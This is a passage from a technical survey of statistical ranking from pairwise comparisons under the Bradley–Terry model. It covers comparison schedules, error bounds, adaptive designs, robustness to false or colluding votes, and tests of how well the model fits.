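| Two halves, all pairs between them | n²/N | 1.0 |
| Star, where all items meet one central item | n²/N | 2 |
| Two round robins joined by one pair | between n³/N and n⁴/N | 14 |
| Ring | between n³/N and n⁴/N | 17 |
| Chain | between n³/N and n⁴/N | 34 |

For the last three schedules, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of n. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the error is proportional to the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of the Laplacian, which would make the error of order n³/N for these schedules. The resistance calculation is consistent with this, since the multiples in the last column grow in proportion to n. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the chain and the two joined round robins had the largest errors, and the round robin and the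 star had the smallest.

A good schedule can use few different pairs. An expander, a graph with no bottlenecks even though each item has only a few opponents, achieves the same rate as a round robin. In a large random schedule where every item has exactly four opponents, the resistances imply a squared error about 1.5 times that of a round robin with the same number of comparisons. With 20 opponents, the factor is 1.06. For 1,000 items, comparing each pair in the 20-opponent schedule once takes 10,000 comparisons, whereas a round robin takes 499,500.

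The star is riskier than its rate suggests, partly because its comparisons can carry little information. If the central item scores 3 above all the others, each comparison gives less than a fifth of the information that a comparison between equals would. The star also depends entirely on the BTL model, or another model that turns score differences into known probabilities. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) considers a weaker assumption, under which the better item only has to win with at least a fixed probability above one half. Under this assumption, a connected graph does not guarantee the right order, even with unlimited data, if a constant share of the items are never compared with each other. For example, suppose the better item wins 75% of the time in every pair, and the centre of the star is the weakest item. Every other item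 beats it 75% of the time, so the results are the same whatever the order of the others.

### Bounds for every pair of items

Finding the top K items requires entrywise error bounds, but the leave-one-out proofs of these bounds rely on the uniformity of Erdős–Rényi graphs. An earlier entrywise bound for general graphs, by Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, could require n times more comparisons than necessary on a sparse Erdős–Rényi design.

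Chen obtained a much tighter bound from the effective resistances. For every pair of items, the error in the MLE's estimated score difference is at most the square root of the weighted resistance between them, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the score differences between compared items. The bound also includes a remainder, which the proof requires to be small compared with the main error for every compared pair. This condition holds once every pair has been compared often enough, but it is difficult to check for a given graph.

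Chen applied the bound to schedules in which items are arranged in a line and each is compared only with the r nearest on either side. Current between two distant items must pass through up to n/r stretches in series, each with about r² parallel links, for a total resistance of order n/r³. Leaving the first of the two items and entering the second adds a resistance of order 1/r. The distance between the items therefore stops mattering much once r reaches about √n.

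For example, suppose there are 10,000 items of similar strength and each chosen pair is compared once. If each item is compared with the 10 nearest on either side, the difference between two items 5,000 places apart has a standard error of about 7. With the 100 nearest on either side, that standard error falls to 0.3, and the figure for immediate neighbours is 0.2. These figures are predictions from the resistances. Chen's proof for the MLE requires rL to be at least a constant times n log n. With a constant of 1 and r = 100, it requires more than 900 comparisons per pair. He also gives a divide-and-conquer algorithm with near-optimal guarantees for much sparser data.

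In October 2026, Han and colleagues removed the extra condition. If the dynamic range κ is bounded, their theorem bounds the error in every estimated difference at once by a constant times

√(e^κ · R* · log n) + e^κ (log n)² / λ₂*.

Here R* is the effective resistance between the two items when each comparison is treated as a resistor with conductance proportional to its information. λ₂* is the spectral gap of the unnormalised Laplacian with the same weights, which sums over comparisons instead of averaging. The theorem requires λ₂* to grow faster than (log n)². On an Erdős–Rényi design, λ₂* is of order npL and R* is of order 1/(npL).

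The resistance term comes from a hypothetical single Newton step from the true scores towards the MLE. The error after this step is a weighted sum of the noise in the comparisons, and its variance for the two items of interest is exactly R*. The spectral-gap term accounts for the distance still left to the MLE, which remains because the log-likelihood is not exactly quadratic. Each compared pair contributes roughly its squared error times the current that flows through it when one ampere passes between the two items of interest. Han and colleagues bound the sum of these contributions using λ₂*. Chen's proof needed the extra condition because it followed a whole sequence of steps to the MLE instead of a single one.

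Their main example shows that the spectral-gap term can be a real error. Two items are never compared with each other, but each is compared L times with every one of the other n − 2 items. The two items have scores of log 2 and −log 2, and all the other scores are 0. The resistance between the two is tiny because n − 2 parallel paths connect them. But each of the other items has only 2L comparisons, and the errors in their scores make the MLE overestimate the difference between the two by about 3/(4L), however large n is. With n = 2,048 and L = 20, this bias is 0.038, while the random error has a standard deviation of 0.015. The bias stays larger than the random error until L reaches about 200.

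The theorem has a simple consequence for random schedules in which each pair has its own probability of being compared. If the smallest of these probabilities is p_min and each chosen pair meets once, the error in every difference is at most of order

√(log n / D) + (log n)² / (n·p_min),

where D is the expected number of opponents of whichever of the two items has fewer. The condition is that n·p_min must be much larger than (log n)², which is 48 for 1,000 items. The connectivity threshold is about 7. There is no upper limit on how often the other pairs may meet, so popular items and clusters do not invalidate the guarantee.

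The bound can be pessimistic on real schedules. Han and colleagues fitted the BTL model to the 124,005 matches that 1,076 professional tennis players played between 1980 and 2024, then simulated new results for the same matches. Each player had between 21 and 1,503 matches. The standard errors predicted from the resistances were between 0.15 and 0.45 for the middle 90% of pairs, and the inverse of λ₂* was 0.49. But for nine pairs examined closely, the error beyond the Newton step averaged only 2% to 10% of the standard error. Nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference in 93.6% to 96.4% of simulations, even though four of the pairs had never played each other.

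Confidence intervals were less reliable when a few items had far more comparisons than the rest. In a simulation with 8,192 items, Han and colleagues gave 20 items many extra opponents. The average error in the differences between those 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but the intervals for those differences contained the true values much less often, because the bias had become large relative to the random error.

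### When extra comparisons do harm

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, study a semi-random adversary. The pairs to compare start as an Erdős–Rényi graph. The adversary sees this graph and may add any pairs, but cannot remove any. All comparison outcomes, including those for the added pairs, still follow the BTL model, unlike in the problem of false comparisons. The question is whether an estimator can use the extra data without losing accuracy.

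Extra comparisons can make the spectral method less accurate, as a three-item example shows. Suppose that A and B are equally strong and have met 100 times. Either method then estimates their difference with a standard error of 0.20. Now suppose that each also meets C 100 times, where C's score is 3 higher. C wins about 95% of these comparisons, so they provide little information about A and B. According to the large-sample formulas, the extra data lowers the MLE's standard error slightly, to 0.19, but raises the spectral method's to 0.34. The spectral method multiplies each pair's excess wins by the pair's combined weight, which is 21 for the pairs with C but only 2 for A and B, so the noisy indirect comparison through C has almost as much influence as the direct results.

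Another difficulty is that extra comparisons can weaken the spectral method's guarantees, as Lee, Makur and Singh (2026) point out in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*. These guarantees usually depend on a normalised spectral gap, which reflects the share of an item's comparisons that lead to other parts of the graph, not their number. Extra comparisons within a group reduce this share, so the random walk takes longer to move between groups and the gap shrinks. A weaker guarantee does not necessarily mean a larger error. For example, if all scores are equal and every compared pair has met equally often, the spectral and maximum-likelihood estimators have the same large-sample variance, and by Rayleigh's law extra pairs cannot increase it.

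Lee and colleagues prove that the ordinary spectral method keeps the optimal entrywise rate, √(log n / (npL)), under two conditions on the schedule:

- The gap of the random walk stays above a fixed constant.
- No item's comparisons are too concentrated on a small share of the possible opponents.

Their adversary is weaker than the one Yang and colleagues study, because it must choose the probability that each pair is compared, which is at least p, before the graph is drawn. The constants are also very large. Even in the most favourable case, each item needs more than 10,240 log n opponents, which is impossible with fewer than about 120,000 items.

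Lee and colleagues also show that these conditions hold for a fixed number of equal-sized groups, if pairs within a group are at most a constant factor more likely to meet than pairs across groups. But np must then be at least a constant times log⁵ n, which for a million items and a constant of 1 is about 500,000 opponents each. They attribute this density condition to a result they borrow for the proof, rather than to a limitation of the method.

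### Reweighting, and whether the MLE needs it

If extra pairs increase the error, one remedy is to give them less influence. Yang and colleagues assign each compared pair a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply its part of the log-likelihood by this weight. They look for weights that maximise the spectral gap while keeping the total weight at each item below 2np. Good weights must exist because the larger graph contains the original Erdős–Rényi graph, and giving the original pairs weight 1 and all others weight 0 would work. The algorithm finds weights by approximately solving a convex optimisation problem, without having to identify the original pairs. It runs in time nearly proportional to the number of compared pairs and never uses the results of the comparisons.

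For a bounded dynamic range, the reweighted MLE achieves the optimal entrywise rate if np is at least a constant times log n and npL is at least a constant times log³ n. The second condition is why the method is only "within log² n" of optimal. Finding the top K items requires npL of order log n / Δ², which already exceeds log³ n when the gap Δ is below 1/log n, or 0.145 for 1,000 items. With larger gaps, the guarantee can require up to log² n times as many comparisons as necessary, or 48 times as many for 1,000 items.

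Lee and colleagues apply the same weights to the spectral method. Their error bound has an additional term equal to the optimal rate times √n/(np), up to constants. The bound is therefore optimal only if each item has at least about √n opponents in the original graph, or 1,000 for a million items. They suspect that a better proof could cover sparser graphs. In simulations with 30 to 135 items in three unevenly connected groups, reweighting reduced the spectral method's entrywise error, but it helped little on Erdős–Rényi graphs.

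The newer theorem of Han and colleagues suggests that the MLE does not need reweighting. Adding pairs cannot increase any resistance (Rayleigh's law) or reduce the unnormalised spectral gap, so the original random graph guarantees a gap of order npL whatever the adversary adds. Since the theorem holds for any fixed graph, the plain MLE is also safe against the stronger adversary.

| | Reweighted MLE, Yang and colleagues | Reweighted spectral method, Lee and colleagues | Plain MLE, from the theorem of Han and colleagues |
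|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pairs | Any, chosen after seeing the graph | Random, with probabilities set in advance | Any, chosen after seeing the graph |
| Opponents per item in the original graph, np | At least a multiple of log n | At least a multiple of log n; about √n for the optimal rate | At least a multiple of log n |
| Amount of data | npL at least a multiple of log³ n | L at least 10,240 times the squared weight ratio | npL much larger than log² n |
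| Error beyond the optimal rate | None | √n/(np) times the optimal rate | log² n / (npL) |

All three results assume that the dynamic range is bounded and that the schedule does not depend on the outcomes of the comparisons. The plain MLE's additional error is no larger than the optimal rate once npL reaches log³ n, which is also where the guarantee for the reweighted MLE begins. When the gap Δ is large, the plain MLE can work with less data, and its guarantee requires little more than log n times the optimal number of comparisons.

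Yang and colleagues needed the weights because their error bound depends on the largest number of comparisons any item has, so a single heavily compared item could make the bound much looser. In the example where two items are compared with all the others, their theorem without reweighting requires L to be of order n⁴ log² n, while Han and colleagues need only slightly more than log² n. Reweighting may still help the spectral method, because Yang and Ma's guarantee for uneven designs without weights does not reach the optimal rate.

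### Choosing pairs as the results come in

An organiser who can see the results so far can improve the schedule in two ways. One is to match items of similar strength, since these comparisons are the most informative. If scores are spread evenly over a range of 2, a random pair has an average information of 0.217, so matching items perfectly by strength could reduce the number of comparisons by at most 13%. The maximum reduction is 34% for a range of 4 and 66% for a range of 10. The matching must not be so close that the graph becomes a long chain, but Chen's calculation suggests that about √n opponents on either side of each item are enough to prevent this.

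The other way is to stop comparing items whose place is already clear, which can save much more. Heckel, Shah and colleagues analysed this in *Active ranking from pairwise comparisons and when parametric assumptions do not help* (2019). They rank items by their Borda score, an item's average probability of beating the others. Their algorithm compares each undecided item with random opponents, tracks its share of wins, and stops once a confidence interval places it clearly on one side of the boundary between the top K and the rest. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of comparisons is

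Σ_i 1/Δ_i²,

where Δ_i is the distance of item i's Borda score from the boundary. A fixed schedule has to give every item enough comparisons to settle the closest case.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items have Borda scores 0.02 from the boundary and all the others are 0.2 away. Ignoring logarithms and constants, a fixed schedule needs 1,000/0.02² = 2.5 million comparisons. The adaptive schedule needs 50,000 for the close items and 24,500 for the rest, a total of 74,500, which is about 34 times fewer. If every item were equally far from the boundary, adapting the schedule would bring no comparable reduction.

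Heckel and colleagues also proved that assuming the BTL model, or a similar parametric model, can reduce the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no win probability is close to 0 or 1. The adaptive algorithm does not need a model because it can choose any opponents it needs and directly measure each item's share of wins against all the other items. The star schedule, in contrast, depends entirely on the model to infer the results of pairs that never meet.

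A logarithmic factor can matter in practice, so procedures that are asymptotically optimal down to the constant, such as Goldberger and Rudi's, may still be worthwhile. The error bounds for fixed schedules, including those of Han and colleagues, do not automatically apply to scores fitted to adaptively collected data, because earlier results affect which pairs are compared next.

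## What happens when some of the comparisons are false?

The damage depends on how the false comparisons arise. Random reversals shrink the differences between scores, but more data can make up for this. Votes that always favour one item bias its score however much data there is. Colluding voters can make both the MLE and the spectral method give wrong rankings. Filtering can limit the damage if each voter answers many questions and most voters are honest, but no method works once half the voters are dishonest.

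The corruption fraction ε is the share of comparisons or voters that do not follow the BTL model. Yang and colleagues study a different problem, in which there are extra comparisons but their results still follow the model.

### How false answers move the scores

Suppose that assessors accidentally record the wrong essay with probability ε. An essay that truly wins with probability p then appears to win with probability

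(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

If 20% of answers are reversed, an essay that would have won 90% of its comparisons with another appears to win 74%, and one that would have won 60% appears to win 56%. The better essay still wins most of the time, so the order of the two stays the same. In the 90% case, the apparent difference in score falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Small differences shrink to about 0.6 of their true size. Large ones shrink more, because no essay can appear to win more than 80% of the time, which limits the apparent difference to 1.39.

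This uneven shrinking can reverse the order of items that are never compared directly. Suppose A's score is 4 above C's and the two are compared directly. B's score is 3 above C's, but B is linked to C only through D, whose score is halfway between theirs. With 20% reversals and unlimited data, A appears to be 1.32 above C. Each of the two steps from B to C appears as 0.80, so B appears to be 1.61 above C, ahead of A. This cannot happen to the MLE in a round robin, because there it ranks items by their wins and the better item still has more expected wins.

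Voters who deliberately choose the worse item do more harm. If they make up 20% of the voters, a true 90% preference appears as 72%, but a true 60% preference appears as 48%. The majority favours the worse item whenever the true preference for the better one is below 62.5%, which corresponds to a score difference below 0.51.

Targeted votes support one item regardless of its opponent. If 5% of an item's comparisons are targeted votes for it, its win rate against an evenly matched opponent rises from 50% to 0.95 × 50% + 5% = 52.5%, which raises its score by 0.10. The table shows the bias for other cases, assuming that all the item's opponents are equally strong.

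| True chance of winning | 1% false votes | 5% false votes | 20% false votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.72 | 1.79 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

A weak item gains the most from false votes because it has few real wins. If 5% of votes are false, an item that should win one comparison in twenty wins almost two in twenty.

More comparisons reduce the random error but not the bias. In an even match, the standard error falls to 0.10 after 400 comparisons, and beyond that the bias from 5% false votes is larger. If each voter answers only once, no method can correct this bias, because an even match with 5% false votes produces exactly the same data as an honest match in which the item wins 52.5% of the time. Any estimate must be off by at least 0.05 in one of these two cases.

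### Correcting for random reversals

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, study a population where a share ε of voters have reversed preferences. If an honest voter would choose item i with probability p, a reversing voter chooses it with probability 1 − p. The pooled results look the same as if honest votes had been reversed at random.

If the analyst knows ε, the observed share of wins y can be corrected to

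(y − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.2, this turns 74% back into 90%. Suh and colleagues run Rank Centrality on the corrected shares, then improve the weights one item at a time, as in Spectral MLE, using a likelihood that allows for the reversals. They prove that finding the top K takes a constant times

n log n / ((1 − 2ε)²Δ²)

comparisons, where the gap Δ is on the weight scale, as a fraction of the largest weight. They also prove a matching lower bound up to a constant. The factor is squared because reversals shrink the difference between two win probabilities by 1 − 2ε, and the evidence in a comparison grows with the square of that difference.

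| Share of reversed answers | Comparisons needed, relative to none |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

Simulations with 1,000 items, K = 10 and about 41 opponents per item agreed closely with the formula. When ε was near one half, the number of comparisons needed for a 99% success rate was almost exactly proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

When ε is unknown, the guarantee is much weaker. Suh and colleagues first estimate ε from how answers to two or three different pairs vary together, then use the estimate in the correction. When ε is near one half, a small error in the estimate greatly changes 1/(1 − 2ε). Their upper bound on the number of comparisons becomes n log² n / ((1 − 2ε)⁴Δ⁴). For 1,000 items, a gap of 0.1 and 20% reversals, with all constants set to 1, this gives 3.7 billion comparisons, compared with 1.9 million when ε is known. The only lower bound is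 for known ε, so the true requirement could be anywhere between the two rates. Suh and colleagues did not simulate this version because it needed too much storage.

The two-step approach, rather than the problem itself, may cause the gap. Random reversals bring every Borda score closer to one half by the same factor, so sorting by Borda score does not require knowing ε. If each comparison uses a new random pair, an item's share of wins estimates its Borda score directly. In Suh and colleagues' setting, however, each item is compared with a fixed set of opponents. Its share of wins also depends on how strong those opponents are, and repeating the same comparisons does not remove that effect.

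False answers can't be reliably identified and deleted one by one. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the smallest possible chance of misjudging whether a single answer was reversed, assuming the true scores are known and a reversal has probability 1/2. For a score difference of t, this chance is 1/(1 + e^|t|), which is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. Classifying all of 1,000 answers correctly requires score differences of around log 1,000, or 6.9, at which the better item almost never loses. Filters therefore have to look for suspicious voters or pairs instead.

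### Voters who collude

In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) allow the dishonest voters to answer however they like. These voters, called "Byzantine" after a term from distributed computing, know the true weights, the comparison graph, the algorithm and every honest vote, and they can coordinate. A voter always gives the same answer for the same pair, so asking again does not help.

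Datar and colleagues prove that if a constant share of voters always choose the worse item, the relative error of Rank Centrality does not tend to zero for some sets of weights. The proof uses weights that make half the items strong and half weak. If 20% of voters do this and the dynamic range is 2, the proven lower bound on the error is only about 0.01% of the length of the weight vector.

The real error is much larger. In such a field, a strong item should beat a weak one 88% of the time, but with 20% dishonest voters it wins only 70% of the time. If these voters split evenly between equal items, the results exactly fit a BTL model with a weight ratio of 2.4 instead of 7.4. The spectral method and the MLE both converge to this wrong ratio, with a relative error of 28%. The pooled counts contain no sign of the fraud, so detecting it requires knowing which answers came from the same voter.

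Datar and colleagues' filter uses this information. For each item, which has d opponents in the comparison graph, it works as follows.

1. Pick L voters at random and ask each of them to compare the item with all d opponents.
2. Choose a plus or minus sign for each opponent, and add up each voter's answers with these signs.
3. Find the median of these sums, and mark every voter whose sum is further from it than a multiple of √(d log L).
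4. If the number of marked voters exceeds a limit of roughly 8d, discard their votes on this item.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every possible pattern of signs.

Rank Centrality then uses the remaining votes. An honest voter's sum varies by only about √d around its average, and the median stays close to that average as long as most voters are honest. The signs are needed because colluders might favor the item over some opponents and vote against it elsewhere, so that a plain sum looks normal. Some pattern of signs makes all their false votes count in the same direction. The filter can leave in dishonest voters if they are few or their answers resemble honest ones, because they then have little effect on the random walk.

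If the share of dishonest voters is below one half by a fixed margin and L is large enough, the relative error is, with high probability, at most

480 e^(5κ/2) · max(d/L, √(log L / d)),

where d is the largest number of opponents in the first term and the smallest in the second. The first term reflects the voters who stay below the limit in step 4, and the second reflects deviations too small for step 3 to catch.

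This proves that the filter works in principle, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Giving every item the same weight, without using any data, always has a relative error below 1. With a dynamic range of 2, the bound drops below 1 only if each item has more than five billion opponents. The second term also does not shrink as the number of voters L grows, whereas with honest data the error of Rank Centrality falls in proportion to 1/√L.

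The filter is also slow because it checks 2^d patterns for each item, which is about a million for 20 opponents and 10¹⁵ for 50. A faster version splits the opponents into groups of about log₂ n and checks each group separately. With 1,000 items and 50 opponents each, it checks five groups of ten, or about 5,000 patterns per item. Its running time is of order n², and its error bound is similar, with two terms, log n / L and √(log log n / log n). The second term falls slowly, from 0.53 for 1,000 items to 0.44 for a million.

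With the thresholds from the proof, the faster filter could remove anyone only if there were more than 10²¹ items. Datar and colleagues therefore used much lower thresholds in their experiments, so the theorem does not cover the version they tested. The simulations had 200 items with weights drawn uniformly between 1 and 100, about 106 opponents per item and 100 voters per pair.

- When about 30% of voters always chose the worse item, Rank Centrality's order had almost no correlation with the true one. At that share, the majority is wrong in every pair whose weights differ by less than a factor of 2.5, which is about 60% of pairs.
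- The most effective attack on the filter was for all dishonest voters to follow the same random order. Even then, the filtered error was about half that of Rank Centrality at every share of dishonest voters.
- Under this attack, with between 10% and 20% dishonest voters and as many voters per pair as items, adding items reduced the filtered error slowly. Rank Centrality's error stayed constant.

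They also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and replaced some of the voters with dishonest ones. The full filter gave more accurate weights than Rank Centrality for most attacks and most shares of dishonest voters. The improvement in the order was smaller, partly because five of the ten kinds had similar weights.

No filter can work once half the voters are dishonest. Suppose half the voters follow one set of weights and half follow another. The data are the same whichever half is honest, so no method can succeed with probability above one half in both cases. This limit assumes that dishonest voters can choose any strategy. If an analyst instead knows that a random 70% of the answers have been reversed, reversing every answer leaves an ordinary problem with ε = 0.3.

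### When all the results for a pair are false

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) considers an adversary who controls every comparison between certain pairs of items and can report any share of wins for each pair. The adversary can also delete pairs or invent new ones. The results for all other pairs are uncorrupted.

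The adversary does the most damage by concentrating on the comparisons that link two groups of items. In one example, five items have weights 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and seven pairs are compared, three of which link the first two items to the other three. By changing only those three results, the adversary makes the data fit the weights 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 perfectly, with no contradictions. The weakest item is now second and the strongest is third. In effect, the adversary adds 1.25 to the scores of the first two items relative to the rest.

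Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons per pair, the data determine the true weights if and only if honest pairs outnumber false ones across every split of the items into two groups. This condition is enough because two different sets of weights cannot both agree with most pairs across every split. Suppose we group items together when both sets give the same ratio between their weights. A pair that links two groups can then agree with at most one of the sets, so the sets cannot both agree with most of the pairs that link one group to the others.

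Bottlenecks make this condition easy to break. If ten pairs link the essays of two schools, five false pairs make it impossible to determine the order between the schools, however many honest comparisons there are within each school. In two datasets from earlier studies, Agarwal and colleagues found splits where a single false pair was enough to do this.

An Erdős–Rényi design has no such bottlenecks, and the condition becomes a limit of one quarter on the share of false pairs at each item. An adversary can split the items into two random halves, so that about half of each item's pairs are with items in the other half. Corrupting just over half of those pairs means corrupting only slightly more than a quarter of all the item's pairs.

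This limit is lower than the limit of one half for colluding voters because the adversary controls every answer for a corrupted pair. If one dishonest voter were enough to corrupt a pair, even a small share of dishonest voters would be too many. With ten voters per pair, 5% dishonest voters would corrupt 40% of pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm finds false pairs through contradictions in cycles. Since odds multiply along a chain in the BTL model, the results of A against B and of B against C determine the odds of A against C. If the observed odds are far from these, at least one of the three results is false. A linear program gives every pair a level of suspicion between 0 and 1, and makes the total as small as possible under two constraints:

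- The suspicion in every short contradictory cycle must add up to at least 1.
- The suspicion at each item must not exceed a small share of its number of pairs.

The algorithm deletes the most suspicious pairs and runs a spectral method on the rest. Its guarantee requires the share of false pairs at each item to be at most log(np) / (125 log n). This bound is 0.8% in a round robin and lower otherwise. With 1,000 items and 20 opponents each, it is 0.35%, which does not allow even one false pair per item. According to Datar and colleagues, the same paper has a slower algorithm that tolerates a share of up to one quarter on denser graphs, where the number of opponents grows as a power of n. Whether an efficient algorithm can get closer to one quarter on sparser graphs is still an open question.

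Below this level of corruption, the total error in the weights (scaled to sum to 1) is at most of order √(log n / L). Agarwal and colleagues point out that this matches the bounds earlier papers had proved for uncorrupted data. But sharper bounds for uncorrupted data shrink as the number of opponents per item grows, and this one does not. With 20 opponents per item, it is larger than the sharper bounds by a factor of at least √20, or about 4.5.

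In experiments, the algorithm handled far more corruption than the theorem allows. Agarwal and colleagues simulated 50 items, each compared with about eight others, with about 1,560 comparisons per pair. They then falsified comparisons between two random halves of the items. The error of the filtered estimate hardly changed until the share of false pairs became large.

Randomly placed errors are easier to handle. *Spectral Ranking using Seriation* (2014) studies a round robin in which the better item wins every comparison except for a limited number of random reversals. Its algorithm places items with similar results close together and still recovers the exact order.

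### Is maximum likelihood more robust?

The available evidence doesn't show that the MLE is generally more robust than the spectral method. Agarwal and colleagues tested both without a filter, and the error of each rose steadily as the share of false pairs grew from 5% to 25%. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, showed that an attacker who can only add false comparisons during data collection can put a chosen item first under both Rank Centrality and HodgeRank, a least-squares method.

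Where the false votes fall determines which method they affect more. Suppose half of an item's opponents are as strong as the item and half score 2 higher, and the opponents' scores are already accurate. The table shows how much targeted votes raise the item's score when they make up 5% of its comparisons with the opponents in the first column.

| Opponents in the attacked comparisons | MLE | Spectral method |
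|---|---|---|
| Equal opponents only | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Stronger opponents only | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| All opponents | 0.19 | 0.28 |

False wins over strong opponents influence the spectral method much more than the MLE because of the spectral method's extra factor w_i + w_j. In this example, an attacker who can choose the opponents gains twice as much against the spectral method as against the MLE. If the false votes fall only on equal opponents, the spectral method is safer.

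### Likelihoods that allow for bad voters

Analysts can make maximum likelihood more robust by including false answers in the model. If they assume that a share ε of answers are reversed, the probability that item i beats item j becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(θ_i − θ_j). This greatly reduces the effect of implausible results. A win over an opponent who scores 5 higher adds 0.99 to the slope of the ordinary log-likelihood in the winner's score, but only 0.05 with ε = 0.1. A win over an equal opponent still adds 0.4 instead of 0.5. The method therefore offers little protection against false answers in close matches, where they look like ordinary results. The new log-likelihood can also have several local maxima.

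CrowdBT, an extension of the BTL model, gives each voter a separate reliability. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) also describes a version in which voter u prefers item i with probability

σ(γ_u(θ_i − θ_j)).

A voter with γ_u near zero answers almost at random and has little influence on the scores. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply similar models to judges that are language models. According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), one of them proves that its estimates converge to the true values, and another shows that ignoring differences between judges can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow and centred on biased estimates.

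These models work well for careless voters, but strategic voters need not fit the models' assumptions. Someone who ranks every pair correctly except those involving one favoured item can look more reliable than an honest voter who makes ordinary random errors, so the model may give the dishonest voter more influence.

An older approach, in *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014), gives every comparison its own error term and penalises these terms so that most are zero. The few nonzero terms mark suspected false comparisons. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (2017) points out that the resulting scores are always biased and that finding the most suspicious comparisons takes a lot of computation.

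With many votes on every pair, one can also count majorities instead of fitting scores. An item's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats by majority minus the number it loses to. If 5% of votes always favour an item, they change the majority only against opponents whose BTL scores are at most 0.105 higher. A very weak item therefore gains nothing from them, whereas its BTL score could rise by 0.72. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) studies how robust this rule and the Borda count are when some voters' rankings are false. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) measures this kind of robustness with a breakdown function, and proposes a change that made another consensus rule more robust in experiments.

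### Which rates are still missing?

Huber's contamination model is a standard way to describe arbitrary corruption in robust statistics. Under this model, each observation has probability ε of coming from an unknown and arbitrary distribution. *SquareχPO* (2025) notes that random flipping with a known probability is a weaker form of corruption. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) derives a general minimax rate under Huber's model for one error measure and shows that the rate can depend on ε differently for other measures. No matching upper and lower bounds in ε are known for the scores in the BTL model.

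The closest result is a lower bound in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026). It concerns full rankings of D items under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the BTL model to rankings. With L rankings, the error is at least of order

1 / ((1 − 2ε)√(DL)),

unless ε is so close to one half that the error cannot shrink at all. The bound becomes large near one half, as it should. But for any fixed ε below one half it tends to zero as L grows, so it does not capture the lasting bias from targeted votes.

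As the example of the even match suggests, no method can guarantee an error below about ε in a score difference if each voter answers once, however much data there is. When ε is 5%, this limit hardly matters for 100 essays with 20 comparisons each, because the random error is about 0.48. For 1,000 items with 1,382 comparisons each, the random error is 0.054, about the same as the limit.

An upper bound of the same order would have to limit corruption at each item, not just in total. Each of 100 essays takes part in 2% of all comparisons, so an attacker who controls 5% of the total could decide every comparison involving either of two essays. If the limit applies to each item, the MLE's bias for a single item is at most a constant times ε, provided that its opponents' scores are accurate and the dynamic range is bounded. A proof for all items together would also have to show that errors do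 not build up as they spread between items.

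## What do the estimators recover when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong?

The votes considered here are honest, unlike the false votes of the previous section, but their probabilities do not follow the BTL model. If a schedule compares every pair equally often, maximum likelihood still ranks the items by Borda score, which is an item's average probability of beating the others. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the fitted order can depend on the schedule, and more data does not remove this dependence.

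### Strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose that A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) then requires

P(A beats C) ≥ max{P(A beats B), P(B beats C)}.

Every BTL model satisfies this, because the score difference between A and C is the sum of two nonnegative differences and σ is nondecreasing. Models with other S-shaped curves satisfy it for the same reason. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time.

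SST allows many win probabilities that the BTL model rules out. For example, SST holds if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. Under the BTL model, however, the odds that A beats C are the product of the other two odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat C 69% of the time.

Cycles violate both kinds of transitivity. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) points out that they can appear even if nobody has circular preferences. Suppose that a third of voters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. If every pair is compared equally often, a BTL model fitted to these votes gives all three items the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

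### How often real data reject the model

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops a test that estimates how far the win probabilities are from the nearest BTL model. In a round robin of n items with k comparisons per pair, the smallest typical misfit that any test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nk). With 100 items and 20 comparisons per pair, this is about two percentage points if the constant is 1.

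The test rejected the Bradley–Terry model for most of the time windows tried in data on one-day cricket matches between eight national teams from 1999 to 2017. Part of the reason is home advantage, which the test counts as a deviation because it treats home and away matches separately. For fifteen American football teams, the model fitted well over short periods but not over long ones, probably because the teams' strengths changed.

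Makur and Singh's later test, in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025), also covers other S-shaped curves. It fits scores to half of the comparisons and uses the other half to measure the misfit. If the model were true, the measured misfit would exceed their threshold about 5% of the time. They applied the test to public votes between chatbots, repeating it with many random splits of the data. The misfit exceeded the threshold in about 10% of the splits when they included only the few most frequently compared chatbots, and in about 60% when they included 21.

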